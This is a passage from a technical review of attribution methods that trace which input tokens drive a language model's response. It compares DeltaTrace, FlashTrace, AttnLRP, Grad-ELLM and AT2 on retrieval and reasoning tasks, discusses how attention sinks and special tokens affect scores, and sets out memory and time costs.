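where *m̄* is the average of the slopes weighted by ℓ. This has the same form as the ordinary score gradient, with ℓ in place of the attention weight. It also fixes the saturated head from the previous section, where the ordinary gradient predicted a fall of only 0.02. DeltaTrace's slope is 0.11 per unit of score, which over a drop of 8 gives the correct 0.88.

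Liang and colleagues tested the method on 13 retrieval and reasoning tasks with Qwen3-8B. They masked the highest-scoring tokens in 20 steps and computed the area under the curve of the response's score, where lower is better. Recall is the percentage of the annotated evidence that appears among the top-ranked tokens, except on HotpotQA, where it is the percentage of questions for which a method found every supporting fact. FlashTrace, from earlier in 2026, traces importance back through a response in several steps.

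| Task | AttnLRP, area | FlashTrace, area | DeltaTrace, area | AttnLRP, recall | FlashTrace, recall | DeltaTrace, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find 2 keys | 0.196 | 0.068 | 0.072 | 21.5 | 46.3 | 67.2 |
| Find 8 keys | 0.377 | 0.352 | 0.429 | 7.6 | 7.7 | 13.6 |
| Find 2 values of one key | 0.140 | 0.069 | 0.060 | 25.4 | 53.5 | 77.8 |
| HotpotQA | 0.155 | 0.033 | 0.028 | 87.5 | 75.0 | 85.4 |
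| Mathematics problems | 0.368 | 0.349 | 0.232 | – | – | – |

DeltaTrace had the smallest area of seven methods on 10 of the 13 tasks. On Qwen3.5-9B, which combines ordinary attention with a recurrent form of it, DeltaTrace beat FlashTrace on 9 of 13. The masking test somewhat favours DeltaTrace because both use the same marker, and the test's last step is the masked run that DeltaTrace explains. Recall doesn't have this problem, and DeltaTrace's recall gains over FlashTrace were large. The comparison did not include attention times gradient.

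### The first token and other special tokens

Grad-ELLM scores the first token by the same rule as every other token. The rescaling narrows the sink's lead over other tokens, but if the first token has the highest query-key match, its λ is still 1. Its score can then be lowered only by a small or negative *g<sub>t</sub>* · *v<sub>j</sub>*, the dot product of the gradient and the value vector, as in attention times gradient.

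AT2 scores only the sources a user selects. In the experiments by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, these were parts of a document or of the model's reasoning, so the markers at the start of the prompt stayed in the prompt but received no score. If a user included the first token, AT2 could not discount it within a head. In the password test, the first token belonged to the system prompt and any score a method gave it counted as correct, so that test can't show whether a method overrates the first token.

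DeltaTrace gives a score of exactly zero to every token that is the same in both runs, including any special tokens left in place. This zero results from the set-up and doesn't mean the model could do without the token. The end-of-sequence marker is also a questionable replacement. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* found that inserting this marker usually moved the strongest sink to it, so the masked run may have new sinks as well as missing words.

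For this reason, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) avoided using beginning- and end-of-sequence markers as replacements in *Jacobian Scopes*. Their methods score each token by the length of a gradient at its embedding. One of them, Fisher Scope, follows the change in the final hidden state that most affects the whole next-token distribution. The best of their methods significantly outperformed the better of input times gradient and integrated gradients in 10 of 12 model-dataset combinations.

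Attention sinks can distort these scores even though the formula contains no attention weights. When a model continued a random series of numbers, early tokens had raised scores, which Liu and colleagues attribute to sinks. This is probably because gradients from many positions add up at a sink. The length of the summed gradient reflects the whole sum, whereas a dot product with the sink's value vector could cancel most of it.

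### Computing cost

FlashAttention and similar software compute attention in small blocks and discard the weights as they go, so the weights are no longer readily available. In a model with 32 layers of 32 heads, a text of 10,000 tokens has about 100 billion attention weights, which take up about 200 gigabytes at two bytes each. Storing their gradients would take about another 200 gigabytes.

Several methods avoid this problem. Grad-ELLM needs only the queries, keys, value vectors and gradients for the last position, which comes to about 10 million weights in the same example, but it misses information that reached the last position through other tokens. The gradient at each value vector gives a sum over all positions, as shown earlier, but only without clipping, because clipping requires each product separately. DeltaTrace rebuilds the weights one block at a time, so its extra memory grows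 linearly with the length of the text rather than quadratically. AT2 can recompute the weights it needs from stored hidden states, and the speeds given above include that step.

Computing the product also requires a backward pass, and estimates of how long that takes differ widely. The timings by Cohen-Wang and colleagues imply that a backward pass through Llama-3.1-8B takes roughly four times as long as a forward pass. Liu and colleagues measured 0.027 seconds for a backward pass and 0.069 for a forward pass on a short translation prompt, after switching off the gradients for the model's parameters. Switching these off is worth doing, since attribution doesn't need them, but it may not explain the whole difference, because the two measurements also differ in model, hardware and length of text.

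Each backward pass explains one number, so explaining every token of a 500-token response separately takes about 500 passes. A single pass is enough to explain the log-probability of the whole response. DeltaTrace explains the whole response with two forward runs and one reverse pass. On 16 examples, it took 11.4 seconds in total and used up to 18.8 gigabytes of memory, compared with 12.2 seconds and 21.5 gigabytes for FlashTrace.
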